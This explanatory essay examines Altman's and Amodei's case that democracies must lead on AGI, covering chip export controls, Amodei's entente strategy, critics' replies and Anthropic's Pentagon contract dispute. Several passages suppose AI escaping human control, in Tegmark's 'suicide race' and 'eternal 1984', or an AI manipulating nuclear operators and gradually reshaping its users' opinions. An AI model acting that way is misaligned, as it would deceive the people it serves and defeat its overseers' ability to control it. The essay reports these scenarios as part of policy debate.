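# AI company leaders' arguments that democracies must lead on AGI

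## What the AI company leaders claim

Since 2024 the heads of two American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have argued that the United States and its allies must build the most advanced AI before authoritarian states, mainly China, do. They have made this argument in a newspaper op-ed, long essays and submissions to the US government. The argument bears on which chips American firms may sell abroad, how many data centres and power plants the country builds, and whether it should slow down for the sake of safety.

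### The people and the terms

Altman co-founded and runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei began as a biologist. He recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical research. He then worked at OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes on his weblog. He later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time, and they compete for the same customers.

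Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces another definition to 1997 writing on international security. That definition required systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, so people associated AGI with military strength before OpenAI existed.

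Amodei prefers his own term, "powerful AI". He defined it in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The computers that trained it can later run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Arena Magazine remarked that other people might call this AGI or even superintelligence.

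The argument about nations depends mostly on the millions of copies. Amodei calls powerful AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he means it fairly literally: a government that controlled such a system would gain something like a second population of geniuses and could choose what they worked on.

Amodei also thinks powerful AI is close. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, though it might take considerably longer. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he again gave a year or two, if present trends continued. The expected date has slipped somewhat, but because he still thinks it is near, he wants governments to act on chips now rather than wait for slower remedies.

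A lead is the time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's, and is naturally measured in months. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors, Amodei estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its V3 model came close to American models seven to ten months older. Anthropic, in its policy paper *2028* (2026), puts the American lead at "at least several months" and says that better policy might stretch it to between 12 and 24. Anthropic considers the American lead in chips much larger than the one in models, so it matters which lead is meant. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. A few months' lead in finding software flaws, for example, might matter a great deal to a spy agency but very little to a shipyard.

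A country that does not lead can still be a fast follower, copying a capability soon after someone else reaches it. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which according to Amodei essentially replicated OpenAI's o1 and probably cost very little to produce once DeepSeek had V3 to build on. He said several companies could do this at once because the training method was new and still cheap to scale up, an unusual situation that he expected to end quickly.

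### Altman's two futures

Altman gave the simplest statement of the whole argument in a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?". Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*, summarizes its main points. Altman described two possible worlds and wrote that "there is no third option." In one, America and its allies develop AI for the whole world, share the gains widely and let other countries use it. In the other, nations or movements that do not share those countries' values use AI to cement and expand their own power.

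The United States led in AI in 2024, but Altman thought its lead was far from secure because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and overtake it. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. He warned that authoritarian governments would use AI to keep their hold on power at home and to threaten others abroad. If they took the lead, they could force companies in the United States and elsewhere to hand over user data, and build a new generation of cyberweapons. Amodei would later describe a much broader danger, a global totalitarian dictatorship.

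Altman's remedy was a coalition under American leadership, with four tasks:

- **Security.** The coalition should protect its AI well enough to keep its lead. Much of the worry here is theft, since a rival who steals a model or the data behind it need not catch up by research.
- **Infrastructure.** It should build far more data centres and power plants. As GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* recounts, Altman added that this would create jobs around the country.
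- **Commercial diplomacy.** It should settle rules on export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced technology to certain countries, and on foreign investment. These rules decide who outside the United States gets the technology, and on what terms.
- **Global norms.** It should set up ways to agree on how the world develops and deploys AI. One of Altman's models was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses.

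That last example doesn't fit well with the two futures, because the internet's address system works by having nearly every country use it, including China. "No third option" also leaves out several possible outcomes. Perhaps neither side will gain a lead large enough to matter, or Washington and Beijing will agree on limits. An American government or company might win and then abuse its position, or the AI might escape everyone's control. *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, a statement issued the same day by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called those measures insufficient and asked Congress for more decisive action on safety.

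### Four claims

Altman's op-ed is short and runs several claims together. The case for leading needs four:

1. Whoever leads in AI gains great military and political power.
2. That power is much more dangerous in authoritarian hands than in democratic ones.
3. Democracies can keep the lead by policy, chiefly through chips and infrastructure.
4. Leading is compatible with safety, or helps it.

Altman cited Putin to support the claim about power. Amodei argues that a country without powerful AI would be outsmarted at every turn by a military that has it. He adds that whoever is ahead may extend their lead, since each generation of AI can help build the next.

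Among the actors Amodei fears could use AI to impose authoritarian control, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. He argues that because AI tools need very few people to operate them, a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens.

The policy argument is mainly about chips. Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks refusing to sell them to China may be the most important step available.

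Altman argued that the world could get the most from AI and keep its risks low only if the democratic vision won. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before they have taken proper precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. A comfortable lead would relieve that pressure. This claim, that a lead would improve safety, is stronger than the claim that a lead would merely allow a company to be careful. OpenAI recognized the difficulty early, in its charter, which said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI but also that it feared a late race towards AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help.

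The conclusion needs all four claims. A US senator could accept that AI will bring great power, and that this power would be far worse in Beijing's hands than in Washington's, and still not know how to vote on a package of chip controls and data-centre subsidies meant to keep the country first. If she believes that Chinese labs will match any American model within about four months, as R1 matched o1, whatever Congress does, then the package would secure a lead of only about four months. She may prefer to spend the money on defending American networks, or to let others go first and follow fast. If she believes instead that the controls would work, but that the effort to stay in front would push companies into building systems they cannot control, then an American victory could end in a disaster of its own. That gives her reason to seek an agreement with Beijing that slows both sides.

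If they are true, the claims about power and authoritarian control support a weaker conclusion, that China must not get far ahead. Bauschard's position is close to this. He agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough technological and military capability to deter aggression. But he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

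### The later texts

The main statements after Altman's op-ed are these:

- **October 2024.** In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes the good that powerful AI could do and proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains an advantage in it and then shares the benefits with countries that support the coalition.
- **January 2025.** Amodei responds to DeepSeek's success by arguing for stronger controls on chip exports.
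- **6 March 2025.** Anthropic (2025) sends the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for strengthening American leadership in AI.
- **13 March 2025.** OpenAI (2025) asks the same office for policies to help "democratic AI", its term for AI built on principles such as free competition and no state use of AI to control citizens, prevail over China's.
- **October 2025.** In a further submission, OpenAI (2025) welcomes the administration's view that the American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy.
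- **January 2026.** In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sets out the dangers of powerful AI, including its use by governments to seize power.
- **14 May 2026.** Anthropic contrasts a 2028 in which democracies hold a commanding lead with one in which China has caught up.
- **June 2026.** In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries.
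- **September 2026.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower growth in AI capabilities without giving up the American lead.
- **November 2026.** In a sequel, Amodei outlines legislation to that end and repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Most of these claims come from Amodei or his company, and Altman's views in 2026 have to be pieced together from press reports. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman was talking with the White House about tools the government could use later, if it had to, to slow AI development. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

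### Who gains

Altman and Amodei run companies that stand to gain from many of the policies they propose. Government support for data centres and power plants lowers OpenAI's costs. In March 2025 OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted material, and help expanding the American share of foreign markets, presenting each as a way to stay ahead of China. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to make the AI sector a "national champion". He said every emerging technology industry tells Washington that it is essential to American power and therefore deserves subsidy.

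Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies Amodei supports. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, although Amodei denies that they are a way to avoid competition. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public.

Amodei acknowledges the problem. He calls it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a danger, but he places them fourth on his list of actors to fear. Some of his proposals would also burden Anthropic. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models and for a government power to block their release. He acknowledges critics' reply that established companies often welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. None of this makes the four claims false, but it is a reason to look for outside evidence wherever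 a claim rests on the companies' own judgement, as with the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic says better policy could secure.

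## Why it would matter who leads

Amodei has written more than anyone else in the industry about how much power a lead in AI would bring and what would happen if an authoritarian government held that lead. In October 2024, he also proposed a plan for how democracies should use one.

### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no such tendency towards democracy or peace, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Both sides in a war or a propaganda campaign can use AI, and one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas a better malaria vaccine helps everyone who receives it. He also expects AI to improve surveillance and propaganda, which autocrats depend on. He is wary because American policymakers once believed that free trade would liberalize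 China, and many people thought the internet would favour democracy.

He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. That second purpose goes well beyond self-defence. His plan, the entente strategy, takes its name from a paper that the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, was about to publish. It has four steps:

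1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It secures its own supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. The coalition uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in return for their support. This is the carrot, and he compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
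4. As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was then arguing that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei thinks a world led by democracies would also help citizens put pressure on dictators. The coalition could offer uncensored AI that autocracies lack the skill to block, and dissidents could use it to plan and organize. He warns that this would be a long fight with no guarantee of success.

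In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the coalition's members would keep their sovereignty while coordinating their safety rules, sharing intelligence and producing enough AI-powered drones and cyberdefences to protect one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, followed by any country prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Ideally the whole world would eventually join, but Amodei still wants the disadvantages of staying out to be clear.

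### One power or two

Amodei described two worlds that might exist by 2026 or 2027 in his essay on DeepSeek, published three months after he proposed the entente. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both the United States and China. Otherwise, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, with powerful AI only in the United States and its allies.

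Amodei doubts that a bipolar world would settle into a stalemate, as the nuclear powers did. He thinks China could direct more of its talent, capital and attention to military uses of AI than the United States could, and China also has a larger industrial base. Even if the two countries had equally good models, China might therefore build the stronger military and eventually lead in everything.

Amodei's case for the unipolar world depends on AI that helps to build better AI. Suppose American models become able to do most AI research a year before Chinese models can. For that year, American labs have, in effect, a huge extra research staff that Chinese labs lack. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States may be more than a year ahead. A temporary lead could then become durable, though Amodei says only that this is possible.

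In a footnote he adds that the goal is to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that "everyone should be able to benefit from AI." The second point fits poorly with the entente, because offering benefits works as an incentive only if the coalition can withhold some of them from countries that refuse its bargain. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only options.

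People disagree about whether a short lead can become a long one, and Amodei's texts differ in emphasis. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he assumed that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine" because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of a "runaway advantage" that rivals might find hard to overcome.

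An analysis in Lawfare, a journal of law and national security, argues instead that a temporary lead in AI should bring only small rewards, because weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them and software is easier to copy than hardware. The only lasting way to win, it argues, would be to use the lead to disable the rival permanently. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI development has no single threshold at which one side wins. Anthropic accepts this in its *2028* paper, which says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But Anthropic still expects an advantage to compound, since a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better methods.

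The lead has shown little sign of compounding so far. Amodei in January 2025 and Anthropic in May 2026 both estimated it in months. Anthropic blames the lack of compounding on gaps in the chip controls and on Chinese labs copying American models. It may also be that the lead will compound substantially only when AI does most of the research, in which case these estimates are of little use for predicting what comes next.

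### From better models to military power

Critics often discuss Amodei's fear in terms of a "decisive strategic advantage." *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Amodei doesn't normally use the phrase, but his June 2026 essay describes how such an advantage could arise. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence, and so on. A nation without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, might then be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

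Three years is longer than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes better policy could secure, and several times the lead that Anthropic thought America had in May.

Bauschard asks how a lead in models would become military dominance. Turning a higher benchmark score into drones would still require sourcing minerals, building factories, training engineers and moving equipment to where the fighting is. The United States might have the better mathematical model while China has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as American systems being unable to detect Chinese cyberattacks on American weapons or repair the damage. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* says that Putin may have invaded Ukraine in 2022 expecting something like his quick seizure of Crimea, and that a partial advantage in AI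 could tempt a leader into the same mistake.

Amodei partly concedes the point about factories. He expects China to win if the two countries' models are equal, because it has the larger industrial base. If factories matter that much at parity, they should also help China withstand a modest American lead.

The best reply concerns capabilities that don't need factories. Anthropic argues that a government could field new abilities in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms in "weeks, not years". Its main example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist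 Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. This passes Bauschard's test, because it is a specific gap that changes what one side can do to the other. A lead of months could matter a great deal in cyber conflict, but the case that it would let one country conquer another is much weaker.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to conquest, since a country facing defeat by drones could threaten a nuclear response. Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also rely on surveillance and propaganda, so that there was never a clear moment for retaliation, or bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. He admits that all of this may be infeasible and that deterrence may hold, but he argues that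 the stakes are too high to count on deterrence. That argument supports caution but doesn't show that a lead would bring dominance.

### How China might react

Even if a large lead would bring dominance, Beijing would have time to respond first. A lead that Washington sees as protection could look to Beijing like "a closing window". Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders might act before the advantage became permanent if they believed American companies were close to AGI. They could move against Taiwan, attack American interests elsewhere or sabotage the American AI effort.

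The entente strategy is meant to address this by offering China more for joining than it could gain by fighting. But Chinese leaders would have to believe the offer, and Amodei gives them reasons not to. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he names his ideal future after 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved. China's ruling party could reasonably conclude that accepting would mean losing power. Amodei comes close to Bauschard's worry in a footnote, where he writes that disagreement over whether nuclear deterrence still works might destabilize relations between nuclear powers. He doesn't explain how the coalition would get through the period when its lead was growing but not yet secure.

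Bauschard wants the United States to keep enough strength to deter an attack. That strength gives China less reason to strike first than the overwhelming lead the entente calls for.

### Who would control the winner's AI

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied to Amodei's entente proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that, contrary to what both governments might assume, the country that built AGI first would gain no power from it, because nobody knows how to control it. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either reaches the end.

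Tegmark thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone learns to control it. He writes that most work on the problem trains language models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother rather than the eternal 1991 that Amodei hopes for.

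Tegmark proposes that countries instead develop "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as designing medicines or driving cars. Developers would have to hold off on AGI until they could give numerical guarantees of safety, as jet engine makers do for failure rates. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they have for drugs and aircraft, and could then press other countries to follow.

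Amodei agrees that AI might escape human control. Unlike Tegmark, he thinks there is a good chance that researchers will learn to steer it in time, and he doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop developing it. He argues that its military and economic value is too great and that there is no meaningful way to enforce a ban. This is a serious problem for Tegmark's plan, because a government that believed its scientists could control AGI would have much to gain by building it secretly. But even if Amodei is right that a ban would fail, his own side might still lose control of AGI.

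One reader who replied to Tegmark thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger, and suspected that Amodei considers authoritarian rule much more likely. That seems right. Which country builds the system may matter enormously if it can be controlled, but makes no difference if it can't. How much it matters who leads therefore depends on how likely control is, and on whether competing for the lead makes it less likely.

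### Automated repression

Amodei's second claim, that the power of AI is much more dangerous in authoritarian hands, depends largely on an argument about dictators' reliance on police and soldiers. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and those people sometimes refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, for example, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march past, and the regime fell within months. Anthropic argues in *2028* that powerful AI may remove this dependence. A government that used drones and monitoring systems instead wouldn't need loyal police.

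*The Adolescence of Technology* describes how this might work. Armed drones could follow every citizen. AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. A personal AI assistant that someone had used for years could gradually reshape their opinions. An AI "virtual Bismarck" could advise the ruler on strategy. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance on a scale that human officers alone could not manage.

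Surveillance may serve dictators less well than this suggests. A reader's comment on the newsletter Programmable Mutter quotes a summary of unpublished work by E. Yang, who found that China's AI surveillance is poorly suited to predicting political trouble without data from other sources. Citizens censor themselves, so the data leave out what the regime most wants to know. Amodei would presumably reply that a much stronger AI could infer what people hide, though that is speculative. Yang's finding also doesn't answer the point about enforcers, because a dictator who can't tell who is plotting against him is still safer if his forces never refuse an order.

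Another objection is that repression at home doesn't make a country a threat abroad. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs article, notes Amodei's own remark that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI, and argues that Americans should ask whether China is aggressive instead of whether it is autocratic. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery answers that it isn't aggressive. He writes that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border or tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, and that it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. This overstates China's restraint, since Mao's government armed and trained communist insurgents in Burma and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. His argument also wouldn't reassure Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Still, the objection is a fair challenge to anyone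 who assumes that China would try to conquer the world because it is autocratic.

Amodei answers that permanent tyranny inside China would be terrible even if China conquered nobody. He fears a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers are too strong to defeat each other and each represses its own people. But an American lead wouldn't prevent this, because a government doesn't need the best AI in the world to police its citizens. If China were a year or two behind, it would have good enough AI a year or two later. The argument about enforcers supports keeping powerful AI away from Beijing altogether, or using a lead to bargain for limits on repression, but taken alone it gives little reason to care about being a year ahead.

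### Limits on democracies

*Current Affairs* also accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while he works to hand a terrible power to "the world's most lethal military machine". When *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared, The Decoder reported that critics were pointing to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

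Amodei accepts some of this. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but can be attacked by, and he notes that safeguards are already eroding in some of them. He says democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, because democracies could need both to defend themselves. His main fear about them is that too few "fingers on the button" might let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants oversight from outside the executive branch, and he would treat the worst abuses of AI by any government as crimes against humanity.

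By June 2026 he had turned these ideas into legislative proposals. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch controlled by judges. The government could never use fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. Congress would also close a gap in privacy law that lets the government buy data Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.

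### The dispute with the Pentagon

By then, Anthropic had already fought the US government over two of these limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the history as the appeals court told it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out mass spying on Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

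The phrase "any lawful use" matters because of the gap in privacy law. If the government may legally buy Americans' data and analyse it in bulk, a contract allowing any lawful use would let it do so with Claude. Anthropic was trying to use its contract to impose a limit that Congress had not.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

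Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also argued that the ruling conflicts with a northern California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

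The dispute both supports and weakens Amodei's comparison between democracies and autocracies. An American company refused its military's demand and then sued, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. But the Pentagon treated the company's refusal to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as grounds for excluding it as a supplier, and an appeals court has allowed that for now. Amodei's proposed coalition would admit only countries with safeguards like those in his June essay. The United States would not yet qualify, since he says American law still permits the bulk analysis of purchased data.

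## How the lead is to be kept

Amodei wants to preserve the American lead mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China. In January 2025, many investors thought DeepSeek had proved him wrong. The company said its V3 model had cost about $6 million to train, and if good AI was that cheap, a chip shortage might not hold China back much.

### Why cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips

Amodei begins his reply with scaling laws, the pattern in which models improve fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each gain of 20 percentage points requires a model that costs ten times as much.

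Labs also keep finding more efficient ways to train. If a new method doubles efficiency, a model that cost $10 million to train can be trained for $5 million. Most gains are small, around 1.2-fold, but they add up, and Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He says labs spend the savings on training smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much.

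By this reckoning, the cost of DeepSeek's V3 was ordinary. American labs had developed the models it competed with about a year earlier, and a year of normal progress makes the same ability four times cheaper. V3 was also weaker than those models, enough that an American lab could have matched it for about half what they cost. Together, these differences predict a cost about eight times lower. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, the trend predicts a little under $4 million for V3, so DeepSeek's $6 million was slightly worse than expected.

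The $6 million also paid for only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of the number the major American labs had. In his view, the company did well because it had talented engineers and plenty of chips, so its success was not evidence that chips had stopped mattering.

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He said American companies would certainly have the chips. China couldn't make enough good ones, and he doubted it could smuggle that many, because $10 billion of trade is hard to hide, even though $1 billion can be hidden. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, and that these controls would therefore decide whether the world became unipolar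 or bipolar.

The arithmetic is a good answer to the investors. The forecast about millions of chips is much less certain, because it assumes that China can't get by with fewer by using stolen models, copied methods and rented computers.

### What the companies asked for

In March 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each made a submission to influence the AI Action Plan that the White House was drafting. Anthropic (2025) focused on closing gaps in the chip controls. OpenAI's submission, written by its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025), asked for a wider range of help.

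| | Anthropic, 6 March | Lehane for OpenAI, 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Control the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China within the existing rules | Keep existing controls and possibly extend them to more chips |
| Other countries | Require anti-smuggling agreements before high-risk countries host more than 50,000 American chips; lower the 1,700-chip threshold for sales without a licence | Keep three tiers of countries, but widen the first and remove caps on how much computing power a country can buy |
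| Rules at home | Keep the AI Safety Institute and build up government testing of models | Provide relief from state AI laws; protect training on copyrighted works as fair use |
| Energy | Add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Speed up permits; offer tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees |

The H20 was worse than Nvidia's leading chips at the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Reasoning models learn by generating many attempts at a problem and being rewarded for the good ones, so a chip that generates text quickly also helps to train them.

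The threshold and the tiers came from the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. It let close allies buy advanced chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and barred China. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic worried that smugglers would place many small orders to avoid review. OpenAI wanted the middle tier to include only countries that had failed to stop chips leaking to China, and the first tier to be open to all other countries that committed to "democratic AI".

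### What "democratic AI" means

Lehane lists three principles: a free market with fair competition, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within common-sense safety standards, and no government use of AI to amass power and control citizens or to "threaten or coerce other states". None of them requires elections, so a monarchy with open markets could qualify if it promised not to use AI for repression. The ban on coercing other states is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's entente, which relies partly on military superiority.

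OpenAI has applied the term loosely in the Gulf. In May 2025 the company announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, as the first partnership in a programme meant to spread democratic AI. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The strategic case for the project is that the Emirates might otherwise buy from Huawei, but that is an argument for winning customers from China and has little to do with democracy.

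In March 2025 Anthropic warned that authoritarian regimes were courting American AI companies with cheap energy, and that models kept in such countries could be stolen or held hostage. Four months later Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September. Amodei reasonably distinguished between taking a regime's money and giving it control of chips, and he has kept to that distinction in his writing. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks non-democratic countries with large data centres third among the actors to fear. But a company that depends on such investors may find it harder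 to oppose them later.

### China as a reason for everything

Critics say the AI companies use China to justify what they want anyway, and OpenAI's submission lends support to that criticism. The New York Times had been suing the company over its training data since 2023, and Lehane told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American ones lost fair use. Even if American labs need the data, it doesn't follow that they need it free of charge. Congress could let them train on any published work and make them pay its owners a set fee, which would keep them level with China on data but cost OpenAI a good deal of money.

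The argument about state laws is a little better. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. That difference is real, but most proposed bills never pass, and OpenAI didn't show that the ones likely to pass would have slowed frontier research enough to matter against a rival several months behind. The request for more power lines and faster permits is the most closely tied to competition with China, which builds power plants far faster than the United States does.

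At least one idea in Anthropic's submission would have constrained the company itself. Anthropic proposed that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require AI developers to test for them.

OpenAI's support for export controls seems to have weakened since. In August 2025, after Washington had loosened and tightened the rules several times, Altman told reporters that his instinct was that controls don't work, because China might build its own chip factories or find other workarounds. That remark isn't company policy, but OpenAI's October 2025 submission focused mostly on energy and asked for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

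### What Washington did

The government withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, so the changes both companies had proposed to its tiers no longer applied. The Action Plan followed in July and gave each company part of what it had asked for. It promised faster permits for data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, government testing of advanced models, and better tracking of where chips end up. It also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

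US policy on selling chips to China changed direction repeatedly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for such chips case by case.

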